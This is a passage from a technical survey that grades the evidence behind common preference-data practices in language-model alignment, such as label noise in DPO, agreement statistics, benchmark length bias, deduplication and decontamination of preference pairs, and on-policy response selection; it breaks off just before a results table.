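# How Much Evidence Supports Common Design Choices in Preference Data for AI Alignment

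## How preference data is made and what would count as a test

Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt a person or a stand-in AI model judged better. Developers use these records to train language models further after pre-training, which teaches the models to predict text. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that pre-training alone leaves a model that reproduces the patterns in its source text, including harmful and biased ones. Developers commonly use two methods to correct this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model, a network that scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

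Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, for both people and AI models.

### One prompt through the pipeline

A prompt such as "My landlord kept my deposit. Write a short letter asking for it back" might come from a customer, a hired writer or another AI model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew most of the prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from customers of OpenAI's test interface (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, kept at most 200 per user and removed from the training set any that contained personal details. The reward model's training data included about 33,000 prompts.

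The developer then samples responses. A language model chooses each next word partly at random, so one prompt yields different letters. Suppose letter A is eighty words long, names the sum and sets a date for payment, while letter B is three hundred words long and threatens a lawsuit. The model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses. Lambert reports a common assumption that the best responses to compare are "on-policy", meaning they come from the model in training or a close relative. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 pairs.

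A rater then reads both letters, along with instructions on what to value, and marks a preference. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary label before training, with letter A as the chosen response and letter B as the rejected one. The label is relative, so the better letter counts as chosen even if both are poor.

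If three raters see the pair and two prefer A, the dataset can record either a win for A by majority rule or A's two-thirds share of the vote. Coyne argues that the right choice depends on the raters' role, because their disagreement is noise if they apply the developer's own standards but information if they represent a population.

Filtering can happen before or after labelling. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes noisy response pairs before any human labels them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) benchmarks 13 methods that clean datasets after labelling, by deleting suspect pairs or swapping their labels. If the landlord pair is kept, it is used in training along with thousands of others. Few developers describe these steps as fully as the InstructGPT team did, and *Decoding Alignment* (2025) lists no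 comparable detail for GPT-4.

### From a label to a loss

Both training methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and ≻ means "is preferred to". The score of a response is r(x, y). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To train a reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one and log is the natural logarithm.

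Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave the reward model out. RLHF maximises the score while penalising the language model for drifting from its starting point. The best possible model under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, that term cancels, and the loss contains nothing but probabilities that the language model itself supplies:

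$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_i-b_i)\big)$$

The sum runs over the N pairs in the dataset. For each pair, a is the change that training has made to the log-probability of the chosen response, and b is the change for the rejected one:

$$a=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

$$b=\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

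The symbol π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives response y to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually the SFT model. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The implicit reward gap is β(a − b).

Suppose β is 0.1 and, relative to the reference, training has raised the log-probability of letter A by 8 and lowered that of letter B by 12. The implicit gap is 0.1 × (8 + 12) = 2 in favour of A. The table shows the effect of this pair when the label is right and when a rater has clicked the wrong button.

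| | A marked chosen | B marked chosen by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to the recorded label | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Weight of the pair in the training update | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The last row follows from the gradient of the loss, which gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the model ranks it. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting can make the model degenerate. But the weighting also makes label errors more harmful as the model learns. At the start of training the gap is 0, so every pair has a loss of 0.69 whichever way the label points, and a flipped pair cancels just one correct pair. At a gap of 2, a flipped pair's gradient is more than seven times as large as a correct pair's and points in the opposite direction. In a batch of ten similar pairs at that gap, flipping one label raises the average loss from 0.13 to 0.33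 and cancels about four fifths of the combined gradient of the other nine.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show how label errors affect training. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of labels cut the share of pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly from 63.6% to 55.2%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that adding ten points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise. Both experiments added errors to data that probably contained some already, so their noise rates are lower bounds.

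### Agreement and kappa

Nobody knows the true error rate of a real dataset, so developers usually report the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% among the raters who labelled their training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. The agreement rate therefore depends on how hard the comparisons are as well as how careful the raters are.

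Some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater chose at random but kept the same overall proportions of choices. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters compare 200 pairs of letters. Both pick the left-hand letter 73 times and both pick the right-hand letter 73 times, so they agree on 146 pairs, or 73%. They disagree on the other 54, and each picks the left-hand letter in 27 of those. Each rater therefore chose the left-hand letter half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement. Here the raters disagree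 0.54 times as often as they would by chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how evenly raters split their choices between the options. If both raters chose one option 80% of the time, as they might when marking responses safe or unsafe, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, also corrects for chance and adjusts for small samples.

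If all pairs were equally hard and raters judged independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater picked the generally favoured response about 84% of the time. The other 16% of choices would include both mistakes and sincere minority opinions, which an agreement rate cannot separate, so 73% agreement does not mean that 27% of labels are wrong.

### What a fair ablation needs

An ablation changes or removes one step of a pipeline, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect. Holding the rest fixed is difficult, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) comes close. Its experiments start every run from the same SFT model and sort five responses to each prompt into tiers by reward-model score. They first fix the chosen response at the best tier and vary the rejected one, then fix the rejected response at the worst tier and vary the chosen one. Yeh and Li's benchmark holds less fixed.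 Each cleaned dataset replaces the original in both SFT and preference training, so a gain could come from either stage.

The two arms also need equal amounts of data, measured either by number of pairs or by labelling cost. Ten thousand pairs with three raters each cost about as much to label as thirty thousand pairs with one. Matching the number of pairs tests whether extra votes improve a label, while matching the cost tests whether those votes are a better purchase than more pairs. The number of prompts matters too, because pairs drawn from the same ranking overlap heavily. Thirty-six pairs from one prompt therefore carry less information than thirty-six from different prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this overlap caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass.

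*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared picking pairs to label at random with picking them by an uncertainty-based rule, using the same prompts, starting model and labelling budget. The rule gave no consistent gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. Comparing the methods at an equal number of labels does not account for that extra time.

Their results also show why one run is not enough. Training involves chance, from the order of the data to the responses sampled, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds to see how much results vary. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, random selection under one judge lowered accuracy on standard tests by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Only some runs collapsed, so a single run could have shown either a collapse or no harm.

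The last requirement is that an ablation evaluate the model people will use, not just the reward model. Reward-model accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, is easy to measure but gives only indirect evidence about the final model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models and also used each to pick the best of 16 sampled answers. Accuracy and the quality of the picked answers correlated at 0.87. Accuracy predicted much less when 17 reward models were used for full RLHF training. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some top scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained.

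Downstream performance, meaning how the final language model behaves, also needs more than one measure. Under a weak judge, some of Oh and colleagues' models won over 90% of comparisons with their starting point but lost more than ten points on general ability tests.

### The benchmarks

Experiments on preference data use a small set of benchmarks. The first five in the table test reward models, and the other five test the final trained language model.

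| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | How often a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning; guessing earns 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | How often a reward model picks the one correct response out of four, mostly on new human prompts; guessing earns 25%, and a separate part tests questions with several right answers |
| RM-Bench | Reward-model accuracy on pairs that test subtle differences and style |
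| PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) | Reward-model accuracy on questions with known answers and, separately, agreement with human preferences |
| RMB | A reward model's agreement with preference judgments across several skills |
| AlpacaEval 2 | How often an AI judge prefers a language model's answers to those of a baseline model |
| MMLU | Knowledge and understanding across many subjects |
| GSM8K | Mathematical reasoning |
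| IFEval | Compliance with precise instructions, such as starting each sentence with a given letter |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful and informative answers |

Many experiments rely on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and the length-controlled win rate averages the predictions with the length effect removed. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model, and that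 AlpacaEval does not check for them. If training has made a model's answers uniformly long or short, the corrected win rate may be wrong.

### When a filter changes size or length

Filtering out bad pairs also makes the dataset smaller. A smaller dataset usually means fewer training steps, which can hurt a model that needs more training or help one that would otherwise overfit. Comparing the filtered data with the full set therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of removing bad pairs. Adding a comparison with a random subset the same size as the filtered set helps separate the two.

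*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) includes one. Its filter keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO training on two public datasets.

| Training data | Skywork | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 18.13 | 17.84 |
| Random 10% | 19.60 | 16.58 |
| Filtered 10% | 20.56 | 17.92 |

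On Skywork, the filter gains 2.43 points over the full set, but a random tenth of the data gains 1.47, so the choice of pairs accounts for only 0.96. On SHP, the filtered data scores almost the same as the full set, but a random subset scores 1.26 points lower, so the choice of pairs adds about 1.26. Comparing the filter only with the full set would therefore overstate its effect on Skywork and understate it on SHP.

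Yeh and Li compared each cleaned dataset with the larger original and had no such arm. For methods that require choosing what share of the data to remove, they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result, which favours those methods a little. They measured win rates on 200 test prompts, so a rate near 65% is uncertain by about seven points either way. Ties also count as successes, so two equally good models could both score above 50%. On the UltraFeedback dataset, one filter reached a win-or-tie rate of 68% while the average score from a separate reward model fell from 4.11 to 3.89.

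Length also confounds results. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model only for longer answers and reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. A filter might discard the landlord pair and others like it because one response rambles. If the discarded pairs tend to have long chosen responses, the trained model will write shorter letters, and a judge that prefers long responses will score it lower even if the letters have improved. The same judge would overrate a filter that favours long responses.

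Qi and colleagues also checked whether length explained their filter's results. The chosen responses that the filter kept averaged 2,198 tokens (word fragments), against 2,057 in the full dataset, so they trained a reward model on the longest 10% of pairs. It scored 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth, 75.9% for their filter and 78.1% for the full set. Selecting by length alone recovered only about a quarter of the filter's lead over random selection, even though using the longest tenth exaggerates any effect of length. The filter therefore probably does more than pick long responses, at least for reward models. They did not repeat the length check for DPO, where an AI judge's bias toward long answers could matter more.

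### Four grades of evidence

These requirements give a scale for grading each practice in the pipeline.

- **Supported by several controlled comparisons.** At least two separate experiments vary the practice while holding data size and other steps reasonably fixed, and they agree on its effect on the trained model.
- **Tested with conflicting results.** Controlled experiments exist, but the effect changes sign or disappears with the dataset, the model or the measure.
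- **Tested only once or by a proxy.** Either a single controlled experiment exists, or the experiments measure something short of downstream performance, such as agreement between raters or reward-model accuracy.
- **No controlled test found.** Developers describe or recommend the practice, but a search of published work turned up no experiment that varies it alone.

A practice in the last group may still work well, and developers may have tested it without publishing the results.

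## Choosing prompts and removing duplicates

Developers gather prompts from several sources, so the same request often appears more than once. Many teams remove the repeats before training, a step they call deduplication. The term covers four operations: exact matching, matching by shared text, matching by meaning, and limiting how much one user or source can contribute.

Removing duplicates is more complicated in preference data because two records can share a prompt but compare different responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the preference data for Tülu 3, a family of open language models, contained about 6,000 repeated prompts but no repeated pairs, because a large pool of models had written the responses. The researchers removed the repeats because their own recipe used a single model for every chosen response, but they did not test whether this helped.

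### How each operation works

Exact matching compares prompts after light cleaning. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, converts prompts to lower case, removes spaces and punctuation, and keeps one copy of each resulting string. Two versions of the landlord prompt that differ only in a comma will match, but changing "short letter" to "brief letter" in one of them prevents the match.

Matching by shared text tolerates small differences. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built two such tools for web text. One joins all the documents into a single sequence and sorts every possible ending of that sequence alphabetically. Repeated passages then sit next to each other in the sorted list, and the tool deletes the extra copies of any passage of 50 tokens or more. The other tool compares whole documents. It breaks each into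 overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates the Jaccard index, which is the number of runs two documents share divided by the number of distinct runs in both together. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long, so the tool compares short numerical signatures instead, a technique called MinHash. With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, two documents with a Jaccard index of s become a candidate match with probability

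$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

This selects about 2% of pairs with an index of 0.6 as candidates, 30% at 0.7 and 99% at 0.8. A slower check then confirms the candidates that need few edits to become identical.

These settings suit long documents better than prompts. The landlord prompt has 13 words, so it contains nine runs of five words. Replacing "short" with "brief" changes five of them. The two versions then share four of 14 distinct runs, which gives an index of 0.29. The tool would almost never flag them as duplicates, although they differ by only one word. The simpler shared-opening rule that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT catches reused templates, but it can also discard different tasks that begin with the same instructions.

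Developers match prompts by meaning using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 meaning the directions are identical. *RMGAP* groups prompts at a similarity of 0.70 and keeps one from each group. A filter like this could match the landlord prompt with "How do I get my rental deposit returned?" It might also match it with a request for a letter refusing to return a deposit, which has the same topic but the opposite aim. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) reports a similar problem, that general embeddings capture a prompt's overall meaning but miss details of the task, and describes a custom embedding model trained to capture those details.

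Limiting how much data comes from each user or source doesn't require comparing texts. InstructGPT's cap on prompts per user stops one heavy user from dominating the data, even if every prompt is different. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, started with 378,000 candidate pairs, about 93% of them from Magpie, a family of datasets written entirely by AI models. They cut the collection to about 80,000 pairs, 73% of them from Magpie, and the RewardBench score of their larger reward model rose from 92.6 to 93.8. But they also chose which Magpie pairs to keep by quality score and type of task, so the improvement may not have come from limiting the source.

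### What repeats do to the loss

Reward-model training and DPO both minimise an average over pairs, so a pair that appears six times has six times the weight of a pair that appears once. Suppose a dataset has ten prompts with one pair each, and someone accidentally adds five extra copies of one pair. That pair's share of the loss rises from 10% to 40%, and the share of every other pair falls from 10% to 6.7%. If a rater mislabelled the duplicated pair, the error has six times the weight of an error in any other pair. Rankings can create a similar imbalance even without duplicates, because nine ranked responses to a prompt produce 36 pairs, while four produce only 6.

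The extra weight that duplicates give a topic is sometimes appropriate. If six customers asked about deposits, the repeats reflect real demand, and a developer who deletes them trains the model on a different mix of requests than it will receive.

Repeated records can also carry votes. Suppose three raters judged the two letters and the dataset has one record for each, two choosing letter A and one choosing letter B. If z is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss over the three records is

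$$\bar{\ell}(z)=-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\sigma(z)-\tfrac{1}{3}\log\sigma(-z)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(z) = 2/3, where the gap z is about 0.69, so the model learns that A wins two times in three. If deduplication leaves only one record that favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and training pushes the model toward certainty that A wins. A deduplication tool that compares prompts and responses but ignores labels can therefore make a split vote look unanimous.

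### How repeats leak into the test set

Duplicates can also inflate a reward model's measured accuracy when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test pairs have copies in the training data, and the model ranks 70% of new pairs correctly but 95% of the copied ones. Its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 95% = 72.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new pairs.

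Information can leak from the training set to the test set even when no pair is duplicated. If the training set records that A beat B and B beat C, a test pair of A and C adds little, because the training pairs already suggest that A will win. Developers can prevent this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same set. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both sets.

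Collections that combine several public datasets can have substantial overlap. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), a study of reward-model training, removed 2,245 of its 24,806 held-out pairs (9%) because their prompts overlapped with other data. The collection included two versions of UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-labelled comparisons.

Leakage of test prompts into the training data makes deduplication hard to evaluate. Removing the leaked copies lowers a model's score on those prompts even if the model is just as good on new ones, so a fair comparison needs test prompts that have no copies or close variants in either version of the training data.

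### Where the habit came from

The main experimental evidence for deduplication comes from pre-training. Lee and colleagues examined four text collections and found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large sample of the web. Near-duplicates made up 3.0% of C4's training documents and 13.6% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens the model generated without a prompt belonged to long passages copied from the training text. Removing near-duplicate documents before training lowered this share to 0.19%, while removing repeated passages lowered it to 0.14%.

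Deduplication had less effect on how well the models predicted text. Models trained on deduplicated data did about as well as the original model on validation text that had no duplicates. They did worse on text with copies in the original training set, as would be expected if the original model had memorised it. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by almost three points. Lee and colleagues did not test the models on tasks such as answering questions.

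Later evidence for deduplication was less favourable. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained small models on 100 million tokens of C4 and found that test loss was higher when the data was deduplicated. However, the test text came from ordinary C4, which favours models trained on the same repeats. Deduplication was already widespread by then. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) found only two larger language models whose developers had clearly not deduplicated their data, and argued that deduplication is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve predictions, because it makes models leak less of their training data.

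That argument applies only partly to preference data. A reward model outputs a score, so it cannot reproduce its training text, although a language model trained with DPO could. Deduplication tools built for web text can also damage preference pairs, whose two responses are sometimes nearly identical on purpose. *RM-R1* (2025), for example, uses a coding dataset that pairs working code with a copy containing a deliberate bug. Deleting the shared passages from one response would ruin the comparison.

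### The overfitting in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues report no test of their prefix rule or their limit per user. Their evidence about repetition concerns pairs from the same ranking. Each of the K responses to a prompt appears in K − 1 pairs. When they shuffled the pairs, a response from a ranking of nine could therefore contribute to eight separate updates in one pass through the data, and the reward model overfitted.

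They fixed this without removing anything. All the pairs from one prompt went into the same training step as a single item, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, and dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt equal weight. The change also saved computation, because the reward model processed each response only once. Ouyang and colleagues say the change greatly improved validation accuracy and loss, but they give no figures and do not separate the effect of grouping pairs from that of weighting prompts equally.

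The paper also does not report whether the overfitted reward model would have produced a worse assistant. Its SFT results are a reason for caution, because those models began to overfit on validation loss after one pass, yet further passes improved both their reward-model scores and human ratings. Grouping pairs by prompt has therefore been tested only once and by a proxy, though it takes almost no effort to adopt.

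### DEITA's test of diversity

The best-known controlled test of filtering by similarity uses SFT data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who are not the Skywork team despite the shared surnames, developed a selection method called DEITA in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* Its diversity filter goes through the examples one at a time and keeps each one only if its cosine similarity to the nearest example already chosen is below 0.9. (The paper calls this a distance, but the rule makes sense only for a similarity.) The team selected 6,000 examples from each of two pools, kept average quality and complexity close to those of the full pool, and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten.

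| Selection method | Stronger pool (300,000 examples) | Weaker pool (100,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| Variety of topic tags | 6.10 | 4.46 |
| Embedding filter | 6.17 | 4.68 |

The filter beat random selection by about 0.35 in both pools, which is encouraging, but the team reports only one score for each method. The choice of pool mattered more than the filter. In the team's other experiments, which did not hold quality and complexity fixed in this way, random selection from the weaker pool scored 4.93. The filter's performance also depended on the embedding. Representations from the Llama model worked at every threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, while those from a dedicated sentence-embedding model did much worse at some thresholds.

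These results do not settle the question for preference pairs. In SFT, a second similar example mostly repeats the first, but a second preference pair with the same prompt can compare two new responses and teach something different. A preference pair also contains three texts, and DEITA does not specify whether to compare the prompts, the responses or all three. Qi and colleagues argue more generally that many selection methods built for instruction data fit preference data poorly because they ignore the contrast between the two responses. The DEITA team later added DPO training but drew its 10,000 pairs at random, without applying the filter.

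### The nearest tests on preference pairs

*Tulu 3* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. Its team used UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and trained DPO models on 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs built from the same prompts and responses. The largest set contained nearly all six possible pairs per prompt, yet average performance was about the same as with the smallest. Scores fell slightly on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a reading-comprehension test. But adding pairs with new prompts improved several measures. A developer with money for more data should probably buy new prompts before making more pairs from old ones.

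The team also compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in SFT with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, though the best final mixture contained both. The choice of sources made a modest difference. Average scores for 14 published mixtures ranged from 60.5 to 62.3, and those mixtures differed in size as well as content.

*BPO* (2024) used embeddings to select diverse prompts for DPO and got mixed results. Training on 10% of the prompts from SafeRLHF instead of the full set raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.8% to 45.8% and the MT-Bench score from 4.90 to 5.12. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the same method raised the win rate from 18.1% to 20.1% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.71 to 4.11. These comparisons don't include a random subset of the same size, so they don't separate the effect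 of diversity from that of size.

Other experiments do not test the effect of repetition. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used only unique prompts that the model had not seen in SFT, so it did not vary deduplication. *AIR* (2025) tests selecting prompts by how much the scores of their responses vary, and Yeh and Li's benchmark includes filters based on prompt tags. A search of published papers under several wordings found no experiment that removes duplicates from preference pairs and measures the effect, so deduplication belongs in the group with no controlled test found.

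A suitable experiment would be simple. Researchers could start with 50,000 pairs on unrelated prompts and train four versions of the same SFT model.

| Training data | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| 50,000 unique pairs | Baseline |
| The same pairs plus 10,000 repeats | Total effect of adding repeats |
| The same pairs plus 10,000 pairs on new prompts | Benefit of extra data without repetition |
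| The same pairs plus 10,000 repeats, with each group of repeats weighted as one pair | Whether any harm comes from the extra weight |

The researchers would run the comparison separately for exact copies, reworded prompts, and old prompts with new responses. They would also vary the pattern of repetition, since doubling 10,000 prompts may do less harm than repeating one prompt 10,000 times. They would train every version for the same number of steps, with several random seeds, and evaluate both reward models and DPO models on unrelated test prompts. They could then run real deduplication tools on the mixed data and count how many repeats each tool found and how many useful pairs it removed. Finally, they could compare the result with removing the same number of pairs at random.

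### Decontamination

Decontamination uses similar matching tools to remove training items that also appear in benchmarks. It is meant to keep the evaluation valid, so successful decontamination may lower a model's score without making the model worse.

Most tools search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Shorter runs catch more true overlaps but also more coincidental ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for runs of eight tokens that gives rare phrases more weight, and notes that this search misses paraphrased and translated items. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) required runs of 13 tokens, and about 23% of the flagged items were still false alarms. Writing prompts are especially prone to false alarms because they share many stock phrases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore required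 near matches to also share something specific, such as a title or a name, and removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts.

Several popular preference datasets overlap with benchmarks. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that UltraFeedback overlaps with TruthfulQA and that WildChat, a collection of real conversations, overlaps with safety tests. *SmolTulu* (2024) found low overlap in the cleaned preference data for the smaller Tülu 3 model, with 2.7% for PopQA (a test of factual knowledge), 1.2% for AlpacaEval and none for GSM8K or IFEval.

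For reward models, the main concern is overlap with RewardBench. *RewardBench* (2024) warned that some models might have trained on the older benchmarks it took prompts from. After the first Skywork release, the RewardBench team told the developers that about 5,000 prompts in one subset, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the benchmark. An AI model had written those prompts, and the RewardBench team suspected that the model's training data had included the originals. The Skywork-Reward team then measured the overlap in several datasets.

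| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first release | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned release | 460 | 445 |

The cleanup removed 92% of the flagged training prompts but reduced the number of affected RewardBench prompts by only a third. The deleted prompts matched relatively few benchmark prompts.

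The team retrained both of its reward models on the cleaned data, and their average scores went up.

| RewardBench category | 8B model, before → after | 27B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 → 94.7 | 95.8 → 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 87.3 → 88.4 | 91.4 → 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 → 92.7 | 92.0 → 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 → 96.7 | 96.1 → 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 → 93.1 | 93.8 → 94.3 |

If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them. Removing every remaining match gave almost the same results. The team suggests that the deleted pairs may have reflected different preferences from those in RewardBench. Another possibility is that matching prompts gave little advantage, because a reward model is scored on how it ranks two particular responses, and the training data may have contained different responses to the same prompts.

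The cleanup may also have helped by removing pairs with a formatting flaw. *RM-R1* reports that in Magpie Ultra, the subset the deleted pairs came from, every rejected response contains a stray formatting marker and no chosen response does, so a reward model can pick the winner from the marker alone. But if the first release had the same flaw, the cleanup reduced the affected share only from about 34% of the data to 30%, which seems too little to explain much. Gains of half a point could also be due to chance, since the team reports no repeated runs and no comparison with deleting 5,000 pairs at random.

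A better test would score the matched and unmatched parts of a benchmark separately, for models trained with and without the overlapping data. Lee and colleagues did part of this for pre-training. In their test, Transformer-XL, an older language model, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation text with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on text without them. Some of that gap may exist because repetitive text is easier to predict.

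## Choosing which responses to compare

After choosing prompts, a developer must decide which responses to compare. One or more models can write hundreds of replies to the landlord prompt, but a preference pair holds only two. Many developers believe the responses should be on-policy, so that training corrects what the model itself writes. Many also believe a pair should have a clear margin, meaning a large gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Researchers have tested both beliefs in many controlled experiments, and the results conflict.

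### What a pair can teach

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives a formula that makes the conflicts easier to follow. Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt come from one distribution, π_w, and the rejected ones come independently from another, π_l. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

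Training therefore favours whatever is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, even if it is rare in both. Suppose a model sets a payment date in half of its letters to landlords. In the training pairs, 30% of the chosen letters and 20% of the rejected ones set a date. Imitating the chosen letters would pull the model down toward 30%. DPO instead multiplies the odds of a dated letter by

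$$\left(\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.2/0.8}\right)^{1/\beta}\approx 1.71^{1/\beta}$$

The share of dated letters rises from 50% to 63% when β is 1, and to more than 99% when β is 0.1, a common setting. Real training stops well short of this ideal minimum, but the example shows how a model can move beyond both of the responses it learns from.

The formula also gives a reason to use good chosen responses. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, then π_l and π_ref cancel and the trained model reproduces π_w, so its responses can be only as good as the chosen ones. If the data contains no excellent letter, the loss doesn't directly raise the probability of one. The formula doesn't show which effect matters more in practice.

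### The model's own responses or another model's

On-policy responses suit the model because it already assigns them a high probability. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a score that is close to 1 when a model would have chosen much the same words itself. On-policy responses usually scored above 0.9 and off-policy ones below 0.6. However, the quality of a model's own responses is limited by its ability, and a stronger model could supply better ones.

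*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy responses over two rounds of DPO. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback. PairRM, a small reward model, labelled both kinds of data, so the standard was the same for each. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from one round of training.

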